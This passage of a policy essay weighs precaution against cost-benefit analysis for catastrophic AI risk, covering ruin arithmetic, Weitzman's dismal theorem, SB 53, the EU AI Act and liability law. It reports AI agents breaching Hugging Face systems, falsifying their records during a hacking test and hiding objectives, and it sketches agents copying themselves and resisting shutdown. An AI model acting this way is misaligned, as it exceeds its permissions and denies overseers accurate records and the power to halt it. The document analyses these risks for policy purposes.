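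Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Backups qualify because they also help during ordinary power cuts and software failures. The reader who questioned their confidence added that a policy should also do some good if the risk is high, and robust decision making tests policies in both cases.

Policymakers can also adjust policies as evidence arrives. Cosmos Institute recommends supporting several approaches at once, starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and waiting for observable results before spending more.

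Analysts still have to decide which futures to include. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that some good policies look pointless if the list is too short, and bad ones are hard to rule out if it is too long. In the example, analysts who left out the catastrophic attack would find the halt worse than the backups in every remaining future and reject it. If they included every disaster anyone could imagine, they could find a future to justify almost any policy.

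## When does irreversible harm call for precaution?

Comparing the costs of policies works well when people can recover from their mistakes, but if a mistake destroys a whole society, nobody is left to learn from it. The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under its best-known version, from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations agreement, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not put off cost-effective measures just because scientists are not yet certain. Stronger versions also reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous has to show that it is safe.

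### Recoverable harm and ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong version but would use it rarely. They reserve it for actions that might cause ruin across a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. People should not take such an action unless they are nearly certain it is safe. For other dangers, the authors recommend ordinary risk management. Their table of contrasts includes these differences:

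| Ordinary risk management | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Harm stays local | Harm spreads through the whole system |
| People can recover | Nobody can recover |
| Causes are independent | Causes are connected |
| Thin tails | Fat tails |
| Change comes from small trials | Change comes from large designs |
| Weigh costs against benefits | Avoid at all costs |

Connections can turn a local failure into a general one. If a thousand farmers each try a different seed, a bad seed ruins one farm and the others learn from it. But one disease can ruin every farm in the same year if they all plant the same seed, which is roughly how potato blight caused famine in the nineteenth century.

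The properties listed in the table do not always occur together. A natural pandemic can spread around the world although nobody designed it, and a badly designed bridge harms only the people near it. The rows on spread and recovery matter most because the case for precaution depends on them.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite because it lasts for all future time, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. This is the weakest part of their case, because if continuing and stopping both carry some chance of permanent harm, both have infinite expected harm, and comparing expected harm gives no basis for choosing between them.

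### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues think ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear power on a small scale. Researchers have studied its dangers at length, and the harm from an accident is large but local. Fukushima fits this description, since the meltdowns did not threaten other continents. The authors would want precaution if nuclear power grew so much that its dangers stopped being local, though they do not give a figure. (Taleb disclosed that a nuclear industry association had paid him for lectures in 2011.)

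They argue that genetically modified crops do call for precaution because the crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. In 2014 these crops also made up almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans grown in the United States, so an undiscovered flaw could affect most of the supply at once. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variety usually dies out before it spreads far.

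The economist Martin Weitzman took catastrophic risks just as seriously but disagreed about the crops. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so a plant that people have altered for their own purposes is unlikely to outcompete wild plants that have survived millions of years of selection.

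Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a global disaster. That is good evidence against a large risk but not against a small one. If the chance of ruin were 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 30 years would be only about 4 percent (0.9^30). If it were 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 97 percent. A few years without an AI disaster would be even weaker evidence.

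### Repeated exposure

The best argument for treating ruin differently does not need infinite harm. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin, and people take it *n* times. They have to survive every time, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of ruin is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, it grows like this:

| Times people take the risk | Chance of ruin |
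|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 9.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 5,000 | 99.3 percent |

If each of 1,000 independent exposures carries a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin overall is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 1,000 overstates the chance as 100 percent because it counts disasters after the first, although ruin can happen only once.

The calculation assumes the risk is the same each time. If people learned from each exposure and halved the risk before the next, the total risk would never exceed about 0.2 percent. If the risk grew, ruin would come sooner.

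It also assumes that the exposures are independent. Suppose instead that a technology has a 0.1 percent chance of having a fatal flaw, and that any such flaw would cause ruin on first use. After one safe use, the other 999 would add no risk, so the total risk over all 1,000 uses would stay at 0.1 percent.

Neither assumption fits AI well. Successive models share methods and training data, so they may share flaws. The risk could also rise as models become more capable, or fall as safeguards improve. The 63 percent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for 1,000 model releases.

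Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That goes too far for very small risks, because ruin could take a very long time to happen. A one-in-a-million chance each year adds up to only about 0.01 percent over a century. But because repeated risks accumulate, a company should not judge each release separately. A risk that looks acceptable once may not be acceptable if the company takes it repeatedly, especially if several companies do the same.

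### The dismal theorem

Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change using the standard tools of economics. Analysts often leave the most extreme disasters out of a cost-benefit calculation because they are so unlikely. His "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which that is a serious mistake, because the result keeps growing as the analyst includes worse and worse disasters. The reasoning has three steps:

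1. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. After a disaster that left people with almost nothing, a little extra food or shelter would be enormously valuable.
2. Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited record. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and allowing for that uncertainty gives the forecast fat tails.
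3. As disasters get worse, their probability can therefore fall more slowly than the value of extra help rises.

A simplified example shows why the third step matters. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster one-fifth as likely but ten times as harmful. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. If each step made the disaster one-twentieth as likely, it would add only half as much as the one before, and the total would settle at a fixed number. (In Weitzman's proof, the quantity without a limit is the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption.)

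To get a usable answer, Weitzman set a limit based on how much a society values its own survival. If it values survival at 1,000 times its current consumption, it would give up about 83 percent of that consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. At 100 times, roughly the estimated value of one person's life relative to that person's consumption, the same formula gives 33 percent. The answer depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Weitzman did not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis, but he thought anyone who left out the worst outcomes should have to justify it.

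William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives several cases in which it fails:

- *The worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.* Otherwise, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which no real society would do.
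- *The tail is not fat enough.* Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Given the tail he found, the theorem would apply only if people disliked risk more than they usually seem to.
- *The uncertain quantity has an upper limit.* He used ancient ice to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

His evidence from 188 countries is less reassuring than it looks, because when one country's economy collapses, others can send aid, but nobody could if the whole world's economy collapsed. His first objection is the strongest, but Weitzman had partly answered it in advance by pointing out that if analysts replace infinity with a very large number, their results still depend on which number they choose. Weitzman later wrote that he was "far more committed" to the simple ideas behind his approach than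 to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

Nordhaus and Weitzman were closer than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus also wanted analysts to pay careful attention to extreme events, and in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. Both mentioned AI in passing when listing possible catastrophes, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement". Weitzman worried more about climate change, though he said this might be little more than intuition.

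Nordhaus's third escape would be hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how to put an upper limit on the damage an AI system could do.

### Testing three AI hazards

The 2014 paper does not discuss AI, and Taleb's comments in a 2026 interview are about markets, so they are not evidence that he would support or oppose precaution against AI catastrophes. In the interview, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026), he said that "someone will make a lot of money in AI", though not necessarily today's leading companies. He also predicted bankruptcies among software firms and warned that investors were underestimating the risk of a large fall in share prices.

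His test can still help if we ask whether each harm would spread, whether people could stop it and whether society would recover.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread quickly from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But people could disconnect computers, repair the flaws and restore their data, and the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. Ordinary risk management suits most attacks like this, even very expensive ones. The case for precaution would be stronger if an attack could cut off electricity, communications and food in many countries at once, because the people making repairs would need those things too.

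An engineered pathogen could spread without further help from the attacker. Governments can slow an epidemic with isolation and vaccines, but cannot recall the pathogen. COVID-19 did not amount to ruin, but an engineered pandemic could be worse. Taleb and colleagues point out that natural selection works against extremely lethal diseases, because they kill their hosts before spreading. An engineered pathogen would not have gone through that selection.

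Precaution makes most sense before someone publishes a model that could give many people this ability, because publishing is irreversible even if no attack follows. The evidence that models give beginners this ability is still limited, but developers can wait for better evidence only before they publish.

Loss of control can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI regained control after the Hugging Face breach, but it might never have if the agents had copied themselves widely and resisted shutdown. Permanently losing control of systems that society depended on would be ruin in the strict sense, because people could no longer correct the mistake.

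The probability of that outcome is also the most disputed. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 and thinks the constant attention to such "fantasies" has made things worse. He still sees many real risks from AI. His view is a good reason not to plan around extinction within four years, but it doesn't show that a permanent loss of control is impossible later.

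| Hazard | Does it spread? | Can people stop it? | Does society recover? | Where precaution fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cyberattack | Yes, through connected computers | Usually | Usually, though deaths are permanent | Attacks that could disable many essential services at once |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, from person to person | Only slowly | Probably from a disease like COVID-19, perhaps not from a worse one | Before anyone publishes a model that makes it much easier |
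| Loss of control | It could, if agents copy themselves | Yes in July 2026, perhaps not later | Not if the loss is permanent | Before people lose the ability to shut systems down |

### Objections to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that precaution is "incoherent" because restrictions can also cause harm. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, applies his argument to AI. If governments restricted AI, people could miss out on better vaccines and other medical advances, and some might die as a result. A rule against causing harm would then forbid both developing AI and restricting it.

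In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read answers a similar complaint, that a cautious person would never leave home for fear of traffic. Read replies that staying at home is dangerous too, because people need exercise, so a cautious person must consider both dangers. Taleb and colleagues add that one person's death on the road does not spread to everyone else.

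This reply works when delay causes harm that society can recover from. Delaying a vaccine by two years may cause many deaths, which is a serious objection to delay, but people can still develop the vaccine afterward. The reply is less convincing when delay could also lead to ruin, for instance if AI were the only way to stop a deadly pandemic. The choice would then depend on comparing the two chances of ruin. A year's delay would be safer if it avoided a 0.1 percent chance of ruin from AI but added a 0.01 percent chance of ruin from a pandemic, and less safe if those numbers were reversed.

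Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove a source of danger rather than add a technology to counter it, since that technology may bring its own dangers. By that reasoning, a company would need strong evidence before claiming that the world needs its more powerful model to defend against other models.

Read also argues that uncertainty makes precaution more urgent. If climate models are unreliable, warming could be milder than they predict, but it could also be much worse. His argument concerns choices with a fairly small benefit and a potentially unlimited harm. AI fits this description less well because its benefits could be very large. Uncertainty about AI is still a reason to avoid steps that nobody can reverse, since people can often get the benefits later, but it is not always a reason to stop.

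If a harm is infinite, even a tiny probability of it can justify any measure, as Nordhaus's asteroid example shows. Taleb and colleagues reply that people can treat some risks as zero. The Earth has survived trillions of small natural changes, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life on the planet. That reply doesn't help much with AI, which has no such record.

A better answer is to give ruin a very large but finite cost. Suppose a government values the survival of civilisation at $10 quadrillion (10¹⁶ dollars). Removing a 0.1 percent chance of ruin would then be worth up to $10 trillion, but removing a one-in-a-billion chance would be worth only $10 million. The government could spend heavily on serious risks without doing the same for every frightening scenario. It would still need at least a rough estimate of the probability, and people could disagree about the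 value of civilisation.

Sunstein also calls the principle "hopelessly vague". Ethics Unwrapped explains that most versions require a threat of serious harm and a minimum of scientific evidence, but how much evidence is unclear. It concludes that the principle is probably little help with AI, though "better safe than sorry" is still worth remembering.

Taleb and colleagues reduce this vagueness by limiting precaution to harm that spreads and cannot be reversed. Some vagueness remains because they require only a "suspected" risk and don't define "near-certainty". They and Weitzman disagree about crops, which shows that careful readers of the science can reach opposite conclusions.

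Governments could make the trigger for precaution more precise by specifying in advance what evidence would meet it. For loss of control, that evidence could be a test in which a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developers try to shut it down. People would still disagree about whether the test was realistic, but they would be debating a specific result.

### Foreseen but irreversible

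Taleb and colleagues present their precautionary principle as a response to black swans, but they also apply it to dangers with known odds. This makes sense because people may be unable to recover from a harm even if they can foresee it.

Irreversible harm can call for precaution even when the risk is known, as in Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the player knows what could happen and that the chance of dying is one in six. The player should refuse because death is permanent, and more research would not make the game safer.

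Surprising events can also be recoverable, as the unexpected coordination among OpenAI's agents was.

| | People can recover | People cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | A bank loses money when interest rates rise | A player loses at Russian roulette |
| Unforeseen | Agents coordinate in a new way, and their developer shuts them down | Agents escape by a route nobody considered, and nobody can shut them down |

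A company that describes an AI catastrophe in its safety plan has not shown that ordinary risk management is enough. If the harm would be permanent, a good description gives the company more time to take precautions, and it has less excuse for not taking them.

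## What does the law treat as a foreseeable AI risk?

After a disaster, a company may argue that it has a legal excuse because nobody could have foreseen what happened. Recent laws on frontier AI require companies to assess "foreseeable" risks, and courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable before holding anyone liable. Neither the laws nor the courts usually require a precise probability, so a danger can count as legally foreseeable even if experts' estimates of its likelihood differ 250-fold.

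### California's definition

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The full text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, sets three conditions for that harm:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
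- It arises from a single incident.
- The model contributes by one of three routes. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both harm of a specified size and one of the listed routes to that harm. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could contribute to harm of that size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the size and the routes as if any one of them were enough.

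The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model that has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". It did not say who must be able to foresee the harm, or how likely the harm must be. One developer could read "material" as excluding anything with less than a 1 percent chance, while another could include a much smaller chance of a million deaths. But the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns in its findings, so a developer would struggle to argue that any of those was unforeseeable as a category.

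### Harms outside California's definition

Some very large harms would probably not count, even if everyone had foreseen them.

| Hypothetical event | Does SB 53's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes |
| A model helps a terrorist plan a conventional bombing that kills 60 people | Probably not, because conventional explosives are not on the list and a person carried out the attack |
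| A criminal closely directs a model in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | Probably not, because a human was supervising |
| A model acting alone causes $2 billion in damage through 1,000 unrelated attacks | Unclear, because they may not be a single incident |
| A model's actions wipe $5 billion off share prices | No, because the law does not count lost share value as property damage |

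The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people could already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. This last exclusion is a kind of marginal-risk test, but a developer can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same advice.

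A developer does not have to assess an unforeseeable event in advance, but it might still have to report the event afterward. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which by definition has to be foreseeable. But developers must also report any loss of control, or any theft of a model's weights, that kills or injures someone, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A developer might not have to report an unforeseeable event that destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody.

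The Hugging Face breach would be a difficult case. No one has reported any injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying their records during a hacking test, but OpenAI found little evidence that they meant to deceive human reviewers.

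New York's RAISE Act originally set a stricter standard than California's law. The bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to an October 2025 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. A fire in a particular house this year is foreseeable but not probable. Applied literally, a probability standard would exclude most of the rare disasters discussed here. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

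### Foreseeable effects in the European Union

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

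The word "actual" means that an effect can count once it has happened, even if nobody foresaw it. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act adds that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" actual and reasonably foreseeable effects, although a recital only helps courts interpret the law and does not create duties. The EU definition also has no minimum number of deaths. A single death can make an event a "serious incident", and so can a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, so whether the harm can be undone matters legally.

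The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which seems to require estimates that nobody can make reliably. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, allows rough estimates instead. A company may give a range of percentages and losses, or simply rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

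The code also requires companies to consider certain specified risks for every model and then search for others, using information about the model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. Their testing must include open-ended tests meant to find "unexpected behaviours", though no test is guaranteed to find them all.

Companies define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier has to be above what the model has reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or people get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at 60 percent on a hacking test and a model scores 50 percent. If earlier tests understated models' abilities by up to 15 points, a cautious company would treat the model as having reached the tier.

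Companies also have to forecast when they will have a model in a higher tier than their current ones. A company might put the chance at 30 percent within six months and 70 percent within a year, and would have to give its reasons. If the model arrived after eight months, the company could hardly call it a surprise. Forecasting also gives the company time to prepare the safeguards the next tier will need. If it finds that the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it has to fix the problem before going ahead.

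The code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. In practice, this means projecting current trends in AI development and use, which is much less demanding than proving a model almost certainly safe. Companies also choose their own risk tiers and decide what safety margin is "appropriate", so the code's strictness depends on how closely the EU's AI Office examines those choices.

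### What negligence law asks people to foresee

SB 53 does not make developers compensate victims, but it leaves their other legal duties in place. In most countries a victim can sue for negligence, and must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, even if the defendant did not think of it.

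Whether the law treats a risk as foreseeable can depend on the evidence each side brings. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil caught fire while workers were welding at a nearby wharf, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners lost their lawsuit in 1961 because the trial judge had found that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Five years later the owners of the two ships won a case about the same fire. This time the evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire, and that he could have stopped the spill at no cost.

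The second *Wagon Mound* ruling matters more for AI because it means a small chance of serious harm can create a duty to act if the precaution is cheap. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. Under his formula, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. For a possible loss of $1 billion, a 0.1 percent chance would justify spending up to $1 million on prevention, and a 25 percent chance up to $250 million. A company that refused to spend $500,000 would be negligent on either estimate, but one that refused to spend $50 million would be negligent only if the court believed the expert who gave the higher estimate.

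A defendant can be liable for harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The judges held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not escape liability for the Hugging Face breach just because its agents' coordination was unexpected, since harm from agents breaking into someone else's systems was foreseeable.

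This reasoning depends on how broadly the court describes the harm, because almost any disaster is foreseeable as "damage caused by software" but almost none is foreseeable in full detail. Knight noticed that probabilities estimated from similar cases also depend on how broadly those cases are described.

Foreseeability alone does not prove negligence, because a company may have foreseen a harm and still taken reasonable care to prevent it. Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that the known safeguards for closed models, used together, make a model very secure, but not perfectly secure. A developer that skipped most of them would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. A lawsuit over an open-weight model might focus instead on whether releasing it was reasonable.

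### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it was careful. American courts apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

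Foreseeability therefore still matters, but only for the activity's general danger. Someone who stores dynamite can't argue that this particular explosion was a surprise.

It is unclear whether a court would put frontier AI in this category. Only a few companies train such models, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the answer would depend largely on whether the court saw training or use as the dangerous activity. The victim would also have to show that the risk was highly significant, and the parties would again dispute how probable it was. A legislature can avoid both arguments by naming the activity in a statute, as Japan did for nuclear power.

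### The development-risk defence

The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or damage to personal property must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence, known as the development-risk defence, if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

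The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. In a 1997 case about similar wording in the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research, if it was accessible at the time. A published paper describing a flaw could defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it.

AI raises a harder problem because researchers may know that a type of defect exists without being able to find it in a particular model. An English judge faced a similar problem in 2001, in a case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which ones. The judge decided that they could not use the defence because the risk was known. If courts follow that reasoning, an AI company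 could not use the defence for a hidden tendency to deceive, since researchers have described such tendencies. A court that focused on whether anyone could have found the defect in that particular model might allow the defence.

The new directive also extends the period for which a manufacturer has to consider what people could discover. That period now lasts as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control, for instance through updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers therefore can't stop looking for defects on the day of release. Member states may also restrict or remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the earlier directive.

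### When ignorance is cheaper

If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, it can save money by not looking for them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. A test costs $2 million and would find the ability if it exists. Safeguards would then cost $100 million and remove the danger. If the model has the ability and the developer does nothing, there is a 20 percent chance of $1 billion in harm. (The numbers are invented.)

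| | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance is an excuse | $12 million | $0 |
| Ignorance is not an excuse | $12 million | $20 million |

Testing has an expected cost of $12 million, made up of $2 million for the test and a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million. When ignorance is no excuse, not testing has an expected cost of $20 million, which is 10 percent of 20 percent of $1 billion. Testing is then cheaper, but this assumes the developer can pay the full $1 billion. If it would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, the expected cost of not testing would fall to $10 million, and not testing would again be cheaper.

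Courts have partly closed this gap by asking what a company should have known. In 1973 an American appeals court ruled against manufacturers of asbestos insulation, holding that they had to know their products as well as an expert would and to test them. But the victim may still have to show what the missing test would have found, which would be hard if the company has since changed or withdrawn the AI model.

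Duties to investigate before anyone is hurt don't have this weakness. Under SB 53, large developers must assess their models against their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish summaries of the results, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They can redact sensitive material from published documents but must keep the full versions for five years. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. Under the EU code, companies give independent evaluators free access to their models and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

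California's penalties are small by comparison, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. In the example above, a single maximum fine would still cost much less than testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company takes a greater legal risk by making specific promises than by keeping its framework vague.

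### Published warnings and later surprise

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

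Companies include such warnings partly so that investors cannot claim the company hid the danger. But an injured person could use the same words to argue that the company foresaw the harm, since American courts generally let people use a company's own statements as evidence against it. The warning is also no defence against a claim by a bystander, who never bought shares or agreed to take the risk.

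The more specific a warning is, the more strongly it shows that a harm was foreseeable. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a sentence about existential risk in its prospectus did not predict a particular attack on a hospital. The prospectus also warns that a model could gain access to other organisations' systems without its user intending it, and if that happened, it would be harder to argue that the warning did not predict it. Agents from Anthropic and other companies had already broken into such systems that year.

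The wording of a disclosure may matter too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as writing that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization and by other researchers". Saying that people have raised a concern admits less than saying the company shares it. But the distinction might not help the company much in a negligence case, because a reasonable developer would be expected to consider serious concerns whoever raised them.

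Anthropic's statements about the limits of its knowledge could help either side in a lawsuit. The company said that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline, partly because they have become better at hiding their objectives. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. In a product liability case, Anthropic could cite this as evidence that nobody could have found the defect. In a negligence case, the victim could argue that Anthropic released the model knowing it might miss something dangerous. The victim's argument seems stronger if the possible harm was permanent and little would have been lost by waiting.

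Using warnings as evidence could also discourage companies from giving them. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These rules make it riskier for companies to stay silent and somewhat safer to be honest, but a company can still satisfy many disclosure rules by listing everything that might go wrong. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public.

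Warnings from outsiders also count. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, for example, describes an AI-enabled terrorist attack large enough to meet SB 53's threshold. If such an attack happened in 2027, the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that its model had made little difference, but it would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

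## Which policy tools suit each kind of risk?

Policy tools differ in how much people must know to use them. An insurer needs a rough estimate of how often losses will happen. An inspector can work without that estimate but has to know what to look for. Someone who can switch a system off needs neither, provided they notice the trouble in time. The answers to the three questions about a risk therefore narrow down which tools fit it.

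| Can people describe it? | Can they estimate its probability? | Could they undo the harm? | Tools that fit | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Well enough to use | Mostly | Standards, audits, licences, priced insurance | A company's chatbot gives customers wrong advice |
| Yes | No | Mostly | Safety margins, staged release, preset triggers | A very large cyberattack |
| Yes | Either way | No | Strict limits before the step that nobody can reverse | Publishing a model that makes a deadly pathogen much easier to build |
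| No | No | Mostly | Incident reporting, emergency response, redundancy, the ability to halt or withdraw a system | Agents coordinate in an unexpected way |
| No | No | No | Limits on access and autonomy that keep a halt possible | Agents escape by a route nobody considered |

One hazard can appear in several rows. For example, cyberattacks include common break-ins that an insurer can count, attacks that cause a national blackout, whose risk nobody can price, and methods that no one has thought of yet.

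### Standards, audits, licences and insurance

When people can describe and estimate a risk, a standard can set out what a careful company does, and an auditor can check whether a company meets that standard. A regulator can refuse a licence to a company that doesn't. An insurer then charges a company for the risk that remains, which gives the company a reason to reduce it.

Suppose a business has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $5 million through an AI agent's mistake. Its expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer might charge $130,000 to cover its own costs as well. If a safeguard halves the chance of the mistake, the insurer can halve the premium to $65,000. The business then gains from any such safeguard that costs less than $65,000 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

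Insurers have helped to write safety standards before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. It also cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. The lessons helped to reduce deaths sharply, and insurance became easier to get.

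Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect customers' safeguards, refuse claims after gross negligence, or make customers pay the first part of any loss. Ziosi and colleagues don't count passing a risk to an insurer as risk mitigation, because the transfer does not itself reduce the harm.

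AI also changes too quickly for insurers to rely on old claims. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents can do tasks 64 times as long after two years, so claims from two years ago involve very different products. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test a customer's agents directly and use the scores to set the premium, much as cyber insurers pay experts to try to break into a customer's network.

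### Safety margins, staged release and preset triggers

A company that can describe a danger but not estimate the risk can still leave a margin of safety. It can treat a model as dangerous somewhat before tests show that it is, release the model to a few people first, or decide in advance what would make the company stop.

Staged release works well for fairly common faults. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 days of use, a month's trial with 1,000 daily users has about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. A fault that appears once in every 10 million days of use would probably not show up in that trial, but it would occur about ten times a day if 100 million people used the model every day.

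A preset trigger consists of an observable event, an action that follows, and a condition for starting again. On American stock exchanges, for example, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and a 20 percent fall closes the market until the next day. Nobody has to establish why prices are falling. The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

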